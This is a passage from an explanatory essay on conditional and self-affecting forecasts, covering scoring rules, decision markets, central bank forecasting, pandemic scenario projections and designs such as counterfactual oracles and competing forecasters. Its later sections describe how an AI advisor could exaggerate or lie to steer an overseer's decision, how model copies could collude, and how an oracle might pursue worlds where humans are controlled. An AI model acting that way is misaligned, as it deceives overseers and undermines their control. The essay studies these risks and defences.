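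Boeken and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem for this kind of case. It covers ordinary scoring rules, which depend only on the forecast for the action taken and on what then happened. Except for trivial rules, such as giving every answer the same score, no such rule makes accuracy the best policy for every way an overseer might react to forecasts. This holds even if the outcome is forecast-invariant, and whether the overseer's choice is deterministic or partly random. The problem is easier when the overseer's reaction is known. For instance, if the overseer always takes the action that looks best, tying the advisor's reward to the overseer's own success removes the incentive to steer the overseer to a worse action.

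### Can the overseer repair the score?

Chen and colleagues proposed one remedy in 2011. The overseer chooses an action at random, giving each one some chance, and divides the advisor's score by the probability of the action chosen. Suppose it takes the action with the higher forecast 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent of the time. A score for the less likely action is then multiplied by 20, which exactly offsets its rarity. The advisor's average score is therefore the sum of its scores for both actions, whichever one it made look better. In the example above, honest forecasts score −0.25 − 0.19 = −0.44 on average. Reporting 0.2 for the better action adds a penalty of (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 and lowers the total to −0.53, so the advisor no longer gains by lying.

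Decision markets use the same idea. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes them as a separate prediction market for each possible action, combined with a rule for turning the prices into a decision. If the rule is simply to take the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule reliably gets traders to report honestly.

In this example, taking the worse action at random 5 percent of the time lowers the overseer's probability of success only from 0.5 to 0.4875. But the overseer must really take that action when it is selected, and few hospitals or central banks would. Selecting it less often makes rewards highly variable and exposes the overseer to large worst-case losses, according to *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023). At one chance in 1,000, the overseer multiplies the score by 1,000, so an advisor who said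 0.25 and then saw the action succeed would receive −562.5. A central bank could more easily randomize between nearby rates, such as 5.75 and 6.25, where a wrong choice moves inflation by only an eighth of a point. That would test the advisor's estimate of the control's strength near 6, but not its forecast for a rate of 12.

Boeken and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the overseer's choice alone. The advisor gains by steering the overseer towards events with a small p(1 − p), so the overseer should charge only for the other part of the expected Brier penalty, the error term (r − p)². Since p is unknown, the overseer has to estimate it from several cases covered by the same forecast. If an action succeeds in a fraction q of n cases, the estimated penalty is

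(q − r)² − q(1 − q) / (n − 1)

where the last term corrects for the luck in a small sample. Say a hospital uses a treatment on ten similar patients and five recover. A forecast of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0 − 0.25/9, or about −0.03, and a forecast of 0.2 gets about 0.06. The average penalty for a correct forecast is zero, whether the event is a coin toss or nearly certain.

This method works with as few as two cases for each action taken, because the estimate is right on average even when it is very noisy. A hospital can meet that requirement, but a central bank that sets one interest rate for one economy never faces the same situation twice. Even with this method, an advisor who reports 0.2 and 0.25 in the original example gets a perfect average score, because its forecast for the action taken is correct. The lie no longer raises the advisor's score, but it doesn't lower it either, so an advisor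 with its own aims can still lie without penalty. Only an overseer who takes each action some of the time can also penalize false forecasts about the alternatives.

Wang and Pfeiffer avoid the problem by scoring forecasts against a noisy signal instead of the outcome. They imagine a company that must choose between two product lines and has its own signal, such as a small market test. Experts forecast this signal, and the company pays them according to their accuracy. Their pay doesn't depend on which product the company launches, so the company can always pick the one that looks best.

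In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, a signal is right two times out of three. An expert who gives a product a 50 percent chance of success should expect a good signal with probability 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.5. For a product with a 25 percent chance, the probability is about 0.42. The company can convert these numbers back into chances of success by multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1, but this also triples any error in them. In the simulations, learning agents performed almost as well as an ideal reasoner with everyone's information.

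The scheme relies on a signal that is informative, checkable and independent of the experts. If the market test is biased in a way the experts understand, they earn more by predicting the biased result than by correcting it. For a company with no such signal, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one expert a share of the profits in return for its signal. They also suggest paying two experts for agreeing with each other, and using a record of earlier tasks to penalize blind agreement. In both cases the experts must not collude. An overseer who filled these roles with copies of one AI model would have trouble showing that the copies were independent.

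### Does a conditional price measure the effect of a decision?

Forecasting the outcome separately for each setting can mislead even when the forecaster has no wish to manipulate anybody. In a conditional prediction market, people bet on an outcome, and the bets are cancelled if the overseer doesn't take a certain action. The price therefore reflects what traders would expect if they learned that the overseer had taken the action. That can differ from what the action would cause, because the overseer's reason for taking it may itself be evidence about the outcome.

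Suppose the central bank can see whether the driver is 5 or 7 and traders cannot. The bank wants inflation of 2 but sets rates slightly too low to reach it. It chooses a rate of 5 when the driver is 5, which gives inflation of 2.5, and a rate of 8 when the driver is 7, which gives inflation of 3. Well-informed traders will therefore price inflation at 2.5 if the rate is 5 and at 3 if the rate is 8. Anyone who took these prices to show the effect of changing the rate would conclude that raising it by three points adds half a point to inflation, when it actually lowers inflation by a point and a half. If the bank had hit its target in both cases, by setting rates of 6 and 10, both prices would be 2 and the rate would seem to have no effect. Boeken and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the action and the outcome share no hidden cause.

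This problem is at the center of a dispute about futarchy, a form of government proposed by the economist Robin Hanson that would use conditional markets to make decisions. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* notes that futarchy has so far had little practical success. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight (2025) compares conditional prices to the finding that people with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates. Such people are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomized trials suggest that the vitamin itself has only a small effect. A trader betting on whether a random person will die should still consider that person's vitamin D level, even if the trader thinks the vitamin does nothing. An earlier essay, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, made a similar argument using an invented US election in which a society run by futarchy makes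 the wrong choice.

Prices can be distorted even in a pure futarchy, where the market makes the decision and no official's private knowledge can affect it, because traders can also know different things. Suppose a market will choose between two coins and pay a dollar on heads. Coin A has a 60 percent chance of heads. Coin B has either a 40 or a 70 percent chance, with equal probability, and somebody will announce which before the market closes. Bets on B will count only if the market chooses B, which will happen only if the announcement is 70. Traders will therefore pay 70 cents for a bet on B from the start, although B's chance of heads, given what they know, is only 55 percent. An overseer who acted on the early prices without warning would wrongly pick B over A, but waiting for the close would avoid this mistake.

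The distortion thus depends on how much relevant information is missing from the price when the overseer decides. It can be small if the decision is based only on market prices and made at a time everyone knows in advance. It is likely to be large when officials have confidential data and treat prices as one input among several, as a central bank would.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replied that he and others had already pointed out a solution, which is to use prices conditional on random decisions. If the bank tossed a coin between rates of 5 and 8, its choice would not depend on the driver, which would average 6 in both cases. Traders would then expect inflation of 3.5 at a rate of 5 and 2 at a rate of 8, which is the correct difference. Randomizing is also the cure for dishonest scoring, and it has the same drawback here. If the bank randomizes only one decision in 1,000 and cancels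 all other bets, traders tie up their money for a bet that will almost never count. Hanson is right that the flaw has a known remedy, but it only helps an overseer who is willing to randomize.

An overseer can ask an AI advisor what would happen if the bank set its rate at 8 for no particular reason. An advisor who cannot see the driver should answer 2. But the timid bank sets a rate of 8 only when the driver is 7, and the recorded outcome is then always 3, so scoring the advisor against the record would penalize the correct answer. Training or paying an advisor based on the record of ordinary decisions therefore teaches it to forecast what happens when the bank chooses a rate for its usual reasons, rather than the effect of the rate itself.

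### Which interest rate should a central bank assume?

Central banks have published conditional forecasts for decades, but seldom a full menu. Most publish one row, and they have disagreed about which interest rate that row should assume. In 2007 Woodford compared three approaches:

- A constant rate was popular in the early years of inflation targeting. It gave a committee only one number to vary and allowed it to say nothing about its plans. But holding the rate fixed whatever happens to inflation is not a sensible policy, and economic models often respond to it with runaway inflation or with no unique answer.
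- The path that markets expect, the Bank of England's later choice, avoids assuming a constant rate when everybody expects a change. But it gives the committee only one path to consider, with no guidance on what to do if inflation misses the target on that path.
- A path that the bank forecasts for itself is the only one of these that can be consistent with what the bank expects to do. New Zealand had been publishing one for about a decade by 2007, much longer than Norway or Sweden.

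Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2013), in *The Empirical (Ir)Relevance of the Interest Rate Assumption for Central Bank Forecasts*, studied the British and Brazilian central banks, which have both published forecasts under more than one interest rate assumption. They found that the choice of assumption made little difference to accuracy. In theory, forecasts should become more accurate as the assumed rate gets closer to what the bank will really do. But interest rates affect inflation slowly, and the alternative paths are often close together, so other forecast errors can easily be larger than any gain from a better assumption.

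Faust and Leeper object to conditional forecasts for a different reason. In their example, a passenger asks a bus driver when the bus will arrive. The driver knows that the trip usually takes 45 hours, but replies that it would take 48 hours at 60 miles per hour, or 40 hours at 80 with a 1 percent chance of a collision. The passenger can't work out the arrival time without knowing how the driver weighs speed against safety. Similarly, a household deciding on a mortgage wants to know where interest rates are going, and it can't learn that from a forecast that assumes an arbitrary rate.

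Faust and Leeper also checked whether the Bank of England's forecasts made sense as a menu. The Bank published two rows in each report, one for a constant interest rate and one for the market path. Readers should be able to calculate from the difference how strongly the Bank thought interest rates affected inflation, just as we calculated b from two rows above. For reports from 1998 to 2004, the results were erratic. The coefficient for the effect on inflation three quarters later was −187 in one report from 1998, zero in another from the same year, and +32 in early 2000. Rounding probably explains part of this, since the two interest rate paths were sometimes nearly identical and the calculation divides by the gap between them. Whatever the cause, the public could not have learned the strength of the control from these forecasts.

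Faust and Leeper concluded that such published forecasts had been "of little, if any, value", and recommended that central banks publish their honest expectation of their own future rate. They were judging what the public learns, and explicitly set aside what a bank's staff should tell its own committee. Like the bus driver choosing a speed, the committee has to choose a rate and needs to know what each possible rate would do.

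Checking a single row is also difficult, because the bank rarely follows the path that the forecast assumed. Some of the error comes from bad forecasting and some from the change of path. Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, designed a test to separate the two sources of error. It estimates how far the assumed path was from the bank's real expectations and how much that difference mattered, then checks whether information available at the time could have predicted the remaining error. They applied it to 85 forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff and 22 by the Bank of England.

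The results depended on whether each bank was assumed to share the market's expectations of interest rates. Under that assumption, both banks had used information inefficiently. Without it, there was still some evidence that the Fed's short-range growth forecasts were inefficient, but none that the Bank of England's were. Faust and Wright warn that the lack of evidence against the Bank of England could simply reflect the small sample, and that a bank's forecasts could be substantially inefficient for a long time before anyone noticed. Faust and Leeper calculate that even if public information could predict a third of the variance of the errors, which they consider implausibly bad, a test with three predictors and 12 reports would give a p-value of 0.27, far above the usual threshold for significance.

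### The Bank of England turns to scenarios

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, who had since chaired the Federal Reserve, completed a review of forecasting at the Bank of England. According to Aikman and Barwell (2026), who summarize the reactions of people who follow the Bank closely, he recommended that the Bank should:

- retire its "fan chart", which shows a forecast as a widening band of probabilities;
- make more use of scenarios;
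- give less prominence to the central forecast based on the market's path for interest rates.

Commentators also debated a question that the review had left open, which was whether the Bank's committee should publish its own preferred path.

*Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of that committee, explains what had gone wrong with conditioning forecasts on the market path. When the forecast showed inflation missing 2 percent on that path, the public took this as a hint that the committee would depart from it. The committee knew this and sometimes adjusted the forecast substantially to send the right signal. Taylor calls the result "a convoluted fixed-point problem". Conditioning on the market path should have removed the circularity, but it came back because the forecast had become a message about the Bank's own plans.

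The market path also introduced an error. Investors demand extra return for bearing risk, which recently pushed the path above what they expected the Bank to do. On such a high path, inflation should have ended up below 2 percent, but the published forecasts put it close to 2, which made sense only if a boost to demand was coming. The boost never came, and from February 2025 to February 2026 the Bank repeatedly had to lower its inflation forecast and raise its estimate of spare capacity in the economy. Taylor would prefer a path based on the Bank's own models, as in Sweden.

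The Bank has since changed how it checks and presents its forecasts. In January 2026 it published its first Forecast Evaluation Report, which attributed much of its largest recent forecast error, in late 2022, to energy prices and other global factors. Taylor reasonably argues that it is unfair to mark down a conditional forecast because its conditions weren't met. But the Bank estimated the effect of the changed conditions largely with the same models that had produced the forecast. If those models were inaccurate about how energy prices affect inflation, that estimate would be wrong too.

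In February 2026 the Bank of England forecast inflation of 2.0 percent for April. War in the Middle East then disrupted energy markets, and inflation turned out to be 2.8 percent, with energy accounting for almost all of the difference. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April gave three scenarios instead of a central forecast, and the committee voted 8–1 to keep its rate at 3.75 percent. In the mildest scenario, as Reuters (2026) summarized it, energy prices follow the futures markets, households cut their spending, and inflation peaks a little above 3.5 percent at the end of 2026. For the harshest, the Bank's staff chose energy prices at about the 95th percentile implied by options markets.

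The three scenarios, A, B and C, each combine an assumption about energy with an assumption about how far higher energy costs spread into wages and other prices. Taylor's speech places them in a grid with two more, his own T and his colleague Megan Greene's M:

| Energy prices | Weak spread to wages and prices | Usual spread | Strong spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow futures markets | A | T | |
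| More persistent shock | | B | M |
| Severe shock | | | C |

Both assumptions change between A and B, and again between B and C, so a reader can't tell which one accounts for the difference in inflation. Taylor therefore plotted all nine combinations. Energy explains most of the variation in the first year, and the spread to wages and prices matters mainly in the second and third. So a committee that waited a year to see which column it was in would learn very little.

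The grid's two dimensions are drivers of the outcome, and neither is the interest rate, so it shows the committee what it might face but not what each response would achieve. It also includes no probabilities. Taylor argues that scenarios cannot replace a central forecast, because building a scenario requires a baseline to depart from and because people making plans want to know what is most likely. He suggests that the Bank could give the public some guidance on how likely each scenario is.

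### Testing scenarios in the pandemic

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, one of the largest efforts to project an infectious disease under different scenarios, combined projections from several research teams. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examined the 14 rounds of projections that the hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospitalizations and deaths over the following 12 to 52 weeks under four scenarios. These scenarios typically combined two options for each of two assumptions, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant.

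A scenario forecast can fail because the scenario never happens or because the model is wrong, and Howerton and colleagues tried to assess these separately. They first checked whether the scenarios covered what happened, for example whether true vaccine uptake fell between the high and low assumptions. The scenarios did so for 14 of the 19 assumptions they could check. But in half of the rounds, a variant that nobody had planned for became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. It also took about five weeks to get from defining the scenarios to publishing the results, and the Omicron variant made one further round obsolete before its release.

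They then judged the models only on the scenarios closest to reality, and only until an unexpected variant took over. This left 31 percent of the projected weeks. The results were mixed:

- The combined projection's 95 percent intervals contained the true figure 78 to 80 percent of the time. For the typical individual model, this happened only 40 to 42 percent of the time.
- On a score that penalizes both misses and wide intervals, the combined projection beat the assumption that nothing would change by 46 percent for cases, 39 percent for hospitalizations and 58 percent for deaths.
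- It did worse than ordinary forecasts made four weeks ahead, with penalties 41 percent higher for hospitalizations and about twice as high for deaths. Those forecasts usually had the advantage of more recent data.
- It correctly identified whether the numbers were rising, flat or falling 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. It caught only 24 percent of the rises, which are what hospitals most need to know about.

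If the models had been accurate because they correctly linked assumptions to outcomes, the scenarios closest to reality should have produced the best projections. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, projections that used less realistic assumptions, or that extended past the arrival of an unexpected variant, did at least as well.

These results show that a group of models can give useful conditional forecasts a few months ahead, if their forecasts differ enough to offset the individual models' overconfidence. They don't show that the models correctly estimated the effect of any policy. Howerton and colleagues point out that someone deciding whether to adopt a measure needs to know the difference between the scenarios with and without it, and they did not assess that difference. They also lacked the data to check the scenarios' assumptions about restrictions such as distancing.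 The Hub's work informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages in 2022. An earlier round compared futures with and without childhood vaccination, but the United States experienced only one of them.

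## Can an advisor steer events through its forecasts, and which designs prevent it?

An advisor rewarded for accuracy can sometimes score higher by lying about what one of the possible actions would lead to, so that the overseer picks an action with a more predictable result. An advisor that gives only a single forecast has a similar opportunity to steer events whenever people react to that forecast.

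### Why accuracy scores reward exaggeration

Suppose an advisor has to announce the probability that inflation will exceed 3 percent next year. Wage negotiators read the forecast and demand larger raises when the number is higher, so announcing p makes the true probability

q = 0.4 + 0.3p.

Setting q equal to p gives p = 0.4 / 0.7, so the only self-consistent forecast is about 0.571. But an advisor that minimizes its expected Brier score will announce 0.625. Its expected penalty is q(1 − q) for unpredictability plus (p − q)² for error. Substituting for q gives 0.4 − 0.5p + 0.4p², which is smallest at p = 0.625.

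| Announced probability | True probability | Unpredictability | Squared error | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.2449 | 0 | 0.2449 |
| 0.625 | 0.5875 | 0.2423 | 0.0014 | 0.2438 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.2379 | 0.0081 | 0.2460 |

The exaggeration makes high inflation slightly more likely and therefore slightly easier to predict, and this gain in predictability more than offsets the error. The damage is small here: the forecast is wrong by less than 4 percentage points, and the risk of high inflation rises by 1.6 points.

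In nearly every such case, the advisor can raise its expected score by exaggerating somewhat. A small exaggeration of the self-consistent forecast barely reduces accuracy, because the error is squared, while the gain in predictability is proportional to the exaggeration. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, even when there is exactly one self-consistent forecast. It also proves that if the advisor's influence varies smoothly and at random from one situation to the next, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts of 0 or 1.

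Under the Brier score, the error equals the strength of the influence times the distance of the announcement from 0.5. In the example that is 0.3 × 0.125, or 0.0375. The error is therefore larger for events that are already fairly likely or unlikely. If the formula were q = 0.55 + 0.3p, the self-consistent forecast would be 0.786, but the advisor would score best by announcing that high inflation was certain, although its probability would then be 0.85. Once the influence exceeds 0.5, the best-scoring announcement is always 0 or 1. With q = 0.2 + 0.6p, for example, the self-consistent forecast of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25, while announcing either extreme has an expected penalty of 0.2.

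Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random reactions to forecasts over five possible outcomes to see how large the errors get with more outcomes. They calculated the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them; the others took too long. The average distance between the forecast and the resulting truth was 0.100, which is what an advisor would get by overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. The average distance from the self-consistent forecast was 0.152. These calculations describe an ideal score-seeker, not a trained model. The simulated advisors also had a lot of influence, with trend lines that imply an average strength of about 0.56, nearly twice that in the inflation example.

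For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct different scoring rules that make the error as small as the overseer likes, provided the overseer knows a limit on the advisor's influence. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. They prove that every rule with a small enough error has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

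*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models two ways a forecast can change the true probability. In the first, the probability drifts towards the forecast, as in the inflation example. In the second, an extreme forecast pulls the probability back towards 0.5, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because the forecast says the candidate is sure to win. In either model, no strictly proper scoring rule makes it optimal to report the original probability, unless that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. Audits with fines for misreporting reduce misreporting but don't eliminate it. In the inflation example, an expected fine equal to the squared gap between the forecast and 0.571 would lower the forecast from 0.625 to 0.587.

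Chan proposes paying the advisor a flat fee instead of rewarding accuracy, and fining it if it fails an audit. The advisor can then improve its pay only by avoiding fines. This assumes that the auditor can tell what the honest answer was, in which case the overseer may not need the advisor. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose a fine on an algorithm.

By his definition, an honest advisor reports the situation as it was before it spoke, so its forecast can be wrong once published. In his second model, if a candidate had a 90 percent chance of winning before the forecast, announcing 90 percent would lower that chance to about 64 percent, making the published forecast about 26 points too high.

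### When several forecasts would all come true

An advisor can also steer events without exaggerating, by choosing among several self-consistent forecasts, as in the earlier bank-run example. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, which affects how much money the start-up raises and how hard everyone works. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be correct once announced, but 0.8 is unstable. A forecast slightly below 0.8 would make the true probability lower than announced, and one slightly above 0.8 would make it higher than announced.

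All three forecasts are accurate, so you can't tell from the results why the advisor chose one over the others. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 also have the same expected Brier penalty, 0.09 (compared with 0.16 for 0.8), so even a slight preference between them could determine which one the advisor gives and therefore what happens to the company.

An advisor that is willing to exaggerate has even more power. With the formula Heitzig uses for the founder's and investors' reaction, the best-scoring announcements are 0 and 1, which make the true probability of success 0.05 and 0.95 respectively. Both have an expected penalty of 0.05. The special scoring rules of Oesterheld and colleagues would keep the advisor close to a self-consistent forecast but still reward it for choosing the highest or lowest one.

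Rubi and Johannes argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that an advisor told to choose whichever forecast is best for people would need to know what is good for people. Many researchers hoped to avoid that problem by building an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Rubi and Johannes also worry about a very capable oracle that aims for predictability, because the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or under an AI's control. This extrapolates a long way from one start-up and requires an advisor with far more influence than any in these examples, but the incentive is the same.

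### Would a trained AI behave this way?

The calculations above assume an advisor that looks for the best-scoring forecast and takes its own influence into account, but ordinary training need not produce one. A developer might repeatedly publish a forecast, observe how often the event happens, and train the model to predict that frequency. Starting from 0.5 in the inflation example, the forecasts would be 0.55, 0.565 and 0.5695, approaching 0.571. Each result is a fixed target in training, so the model isn't pushed towards 0.625. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several learning methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions, and that prediction markets do too when each trader has little weight.

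In the start-up example, the same procedure would lead to 0.1 from any starting point below 0.8 and to 0.9 from any above it. The starting point would still determine the founder's future, but the model would not be choosing the starting point to achieve anything.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways an AI could still become manipulative. It might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers or market competition might select whichever of many models scored best, which would favor those that made events predictable. Or a model trained only on historical data, where its forecasts could not affect anything, might learn to pursue a good score in general and start using its influence after release. This last possibility is particularly hard to rule out in advance because the training data contain no example of a forecast affecting its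 own outcome.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to separate the advisor's score from the effects of its answer. Their "counterfactual oracle" answers a question, and then chance determines what happens:

- Usually, the system shuts the advisor down with a score of zero, and people then read the answer.
- Occasionally, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the advisor with a proper scoring rule.

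The advisor can earn a score only when nobody has read its forecast, so by the definition of a proper scoring rule, it does best by reporting the probabilities that hold in that case. If the probability of high inflation would be 0.5 without any forecast, it reports 0.5. Exaggerating cannot make inflation more predictable, because wage negotiators never hear the forecasts that are scored.

The design would also preserve the information that a self-consistent forecast loses. In the running example with a driver of 5, suppose the central bank leaves its rate at 4 when it gets no forecast. The advisor would then report inflation of 3, however strongly the bank planned to react.

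Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published forecasts. For example, when the network published a forecast of 6 for a company that would have earned 6 without it, the company earned 7.8.

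The design works only if the advisor cannot tamper with the automatic scoring and events after an erasure still reveal the correct answer. For example, an advisor can learn to answer whether a medical treatment works only if doctors sometimes give the treatment without having seen the advisor's answer. The design also requires that nobody ask another advisor the same question after an erasure, because people would read the second answer and the first advisor would have to predict that answer's effects.

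That last condition may be the hardest to meet. Rubi and Johannes point out that people who lose the answer to an important question will probably rephrase it and ask again. They also imagine two AI companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast chip prices. Each oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people read the other's. With the inflation formula, each forecast would be 0.4 plus 0.3 times the other, and the only stable result would be 0.571 for both. In the start-up example, the two forecasts could settle at either 0.1 or 0.9. Using two such oracles would therefore bring back self-consistent forecasts and, where there are several, the choice among them.

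Learning only from erased answers is also slow. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, the advisor learns nothing from the other 99. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the world model the AI uses for planning, so people never lose a real answer. The forecasts then depend on how well that model represents a world in which nobody sees them. Armstrong (2019) argues in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the approach does not need a reward, and that a system that simply predicts the next item in a sequence can also make counterfactual forecasts.

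Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal is to limit the advisor to a short list of answers known to be safe, such as the names of companies on a stock exchange. This restricts the harm one answer can do, but people read every answer, so the advisor can still benefit from a self-fulfilling one. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this design best suited to questions whose right answer doesn't change once it is announced.

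### Does an unread answer describe the wrong world?

Heitzig objects to counterfactual forecasts because anyone who reads one knows that its premise is false. He argues that such a forecast "describes the wrong world" if the outcome depends on what the reader believes. In the profit experiment, an investor who relied on the forecast of 6 would have been wrong, because the company earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

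*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the opposite argument for questions about future risks, where the best prediction is one that prevents itself from coming true. Suppose an advisor expects a flood to kill 200 people if nobody hears a warning. If it announces 200 deaths, the city evacuates and almost nobody dies. A self-consistent forecast would have to be low enough to be true after the city reacts to it, but a low forecast might not persuade the city to evacuate. In that case, there may be no self-consistent forecast.

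Both arguments are sound, but for different readers. The investor wants to know the final result and has no plan to change it, so a forecast that assumes nobody will read it is misleading. The city wants to know the problem it faces and can work out the effect of its own response. An overseer trying to reach a target is usually more like the city.

Even so, the overseer has to know what would happen if the answer were erased. A central bank that lost its forecast might use its staff's estimate or postpone its decision, and the advisor would be predicting the result of whichever it did. The bank could remove the ambiguity by committing to a default interest rate whenever an answer is erased. The answer would then be a forecast conditional on that rate, but the bank would occasionally have to set the rate without advice.

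### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's design keeps the menu of conditional forecasts but has two or more AI forecasters fill it in. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others, so their rewards always sum to zero. The overseer believes the most favorable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best.

Recall the overseer with two actions, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and the single advisor who gained by reporting 0.2 for the better one. With two forecasters and the Brier score, this no longer works:

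- If both are honest, the overseer takes the better action and each earns zero.
- If one reports 0.2 for the better action and the other is honest, the overseer believes the honest forecast and still takes that action. The liar has an expected penalty of 0.34 and its rival 0.25, so the liar loses 0.09.
- If both report 0.2, the overseer takes the worse action and each earns zero. But either could then gain 0.09 by switching to the truth, so the shared lie is unstable.

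Overselling does not benefit a forecaster either. A forecaster who reported 0.6 for the worse action would get the overseer to take it, and would then lose about 0.12 to an honest rival. Making the outcome more predictable helps both forecasters equally, so it gives neither an advantage.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, all forecasters are honest about the best action and the overseer takes it. Conversely, any rule that achieves this while treating all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike must be zero-sum, so Hudson thinks such honesty is very unlikely to arise by accident.

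This improves on the earlier remedy of sometimes choosing an action at random, because the overseer never has to take an action it knows to be bad. Forecasts for untaken actions still go unscored. But if the overseer randomizes among the actions it finds acceptable, it can get honest forecasts for all of them without risking a terrible action.

The actions must be specific enough that the forecast can't influence how they are carried out. Hudson's example is a professor who asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order. A forecaster could still influence the choice of dish, perhaps by predicting that the professor won't enjoy the meal, which would lead the professor to buy something cheap. Describing every action in detail makes the list of options enormous, but the overseer can repeatedly ask which half contains the best one, which takes about ten questions for a thousand options.

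The theory's main gap is its assumption that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If they make separate mistakes, an overseer that always believes the most favorable forecast will tend to choose actions that at least one forecaster has overrated. Hudson proves that averaging the forecasts also works for two forecasters if the overseer's preferences satisfy a standard condition, but this proof assumes that both have the same information. Zero-sum scoring also removes only the motive to mislead that comes from the score. If two copies of one model had a goal that the worse action served, they could give the same false forecast and each would still score zero.

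Hudson trained small neural networks to test whether competition works in practice. The networks predicted which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions, and a simulated overseer used their forecasts to choose an action. The training deliberately let the networks learn from their effect on the overseer's choice. Without competition, they became the most accurate at predicting the outcome of the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the overseer's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and the overseer's results both kept rising.

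In a second experiment, competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. It worked best when the two competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same network. Competing against an identical copy had almost the same effect as preventing the network from learning through the overseer's choice. These results come from a toy setting with a built-in incentive to manipulate, so they show that competition can counteract manipulation there, but not how often manipulation would develop without that incentive.

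### Reporting every answer that a fixed rule allows

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people and tries to remove the advisor's choice over what to report. The overseer fixes a rule in advance that determines which set of probabilities the advisor reports. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers narrowed it in any way they liked and acted on the narrower set. If several sets satisfy this, the advisor reports the smallest.

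A simpler rule would require only that the resulting probability fall somewhere in the announced set. The advisor would then have a choice again in the start-up example, because a set containing only 0.1 and a set containing only 0.9 would both pass. The whole range from 0 to 1 would also always pass, even though it gives no information about the probability.

Under the stricter rule, the advisor builds a set of probabilities. It starts with the probability that would result if it declined to answer, adds the result of announcing that number, and keeps adding the results of possible announcements until nothing new appears. In the inflation example, where the probability is 0.5 without a forecast, it would add 0.55, then 0.565, and so on, approaching 0.571. If answers have to be unbroken ranges, it would report "0.5 to 0.571". Heitzig proves that a smallest set always exists and is never empty,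 so the rule always gives an answer, and that the set contains a single number when the forecast has no influence.

The start-up example shows the weakness of the rule. Heitzig assumes that uncertainty unsettles the founder and that her chance of success is 0.4 if the advisor declines to answer. The smallest set then runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few isolated values up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although both would come true if announced. A variant that includes every self-consistent forecast gives "0.1 to 0.9", which doesn't favor any of them but is nearly useless to the founder. Announcing that range would give her about a 0.41 chance of success.

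The rule also depends heavily on how probable the event would be if the advisor gave no answer. Suppose people react to a range no more strongly than they would to some single number within it. Heitzig's theorem for such cases would give "0.1 to 0.79" if that probability were 0.79, and "0.81 to 0.9" if it were 0.81. The advisor estimates this probability, and nobody can observe it once the advisor has answered. An advisor with its own aims could therefore choose which range to report by shifting its estimate slightly.

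Heitzig proposes separating estimation from reporting. A network estimates how people would react to each possible announcement and is scored only for accuracy, while an ordinary search procedure finds the set. This should remove the incentive to shift the estimate, as long as training never rewards the network based on which set the search finds. Heitzig leaves open how the network could learn about reactions to announcements that nobody ever made. The paper contains proofs and a numerical example, but no trained model.

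### Never rewarding the effects of an answer

LawZero, a research organization founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a design called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that learns from a fixed collection of records. It is trained to estimate the probability that each statement is true given those records, including statements about facts that nobody observed directly. Training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning it may not reward, penalize or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause.

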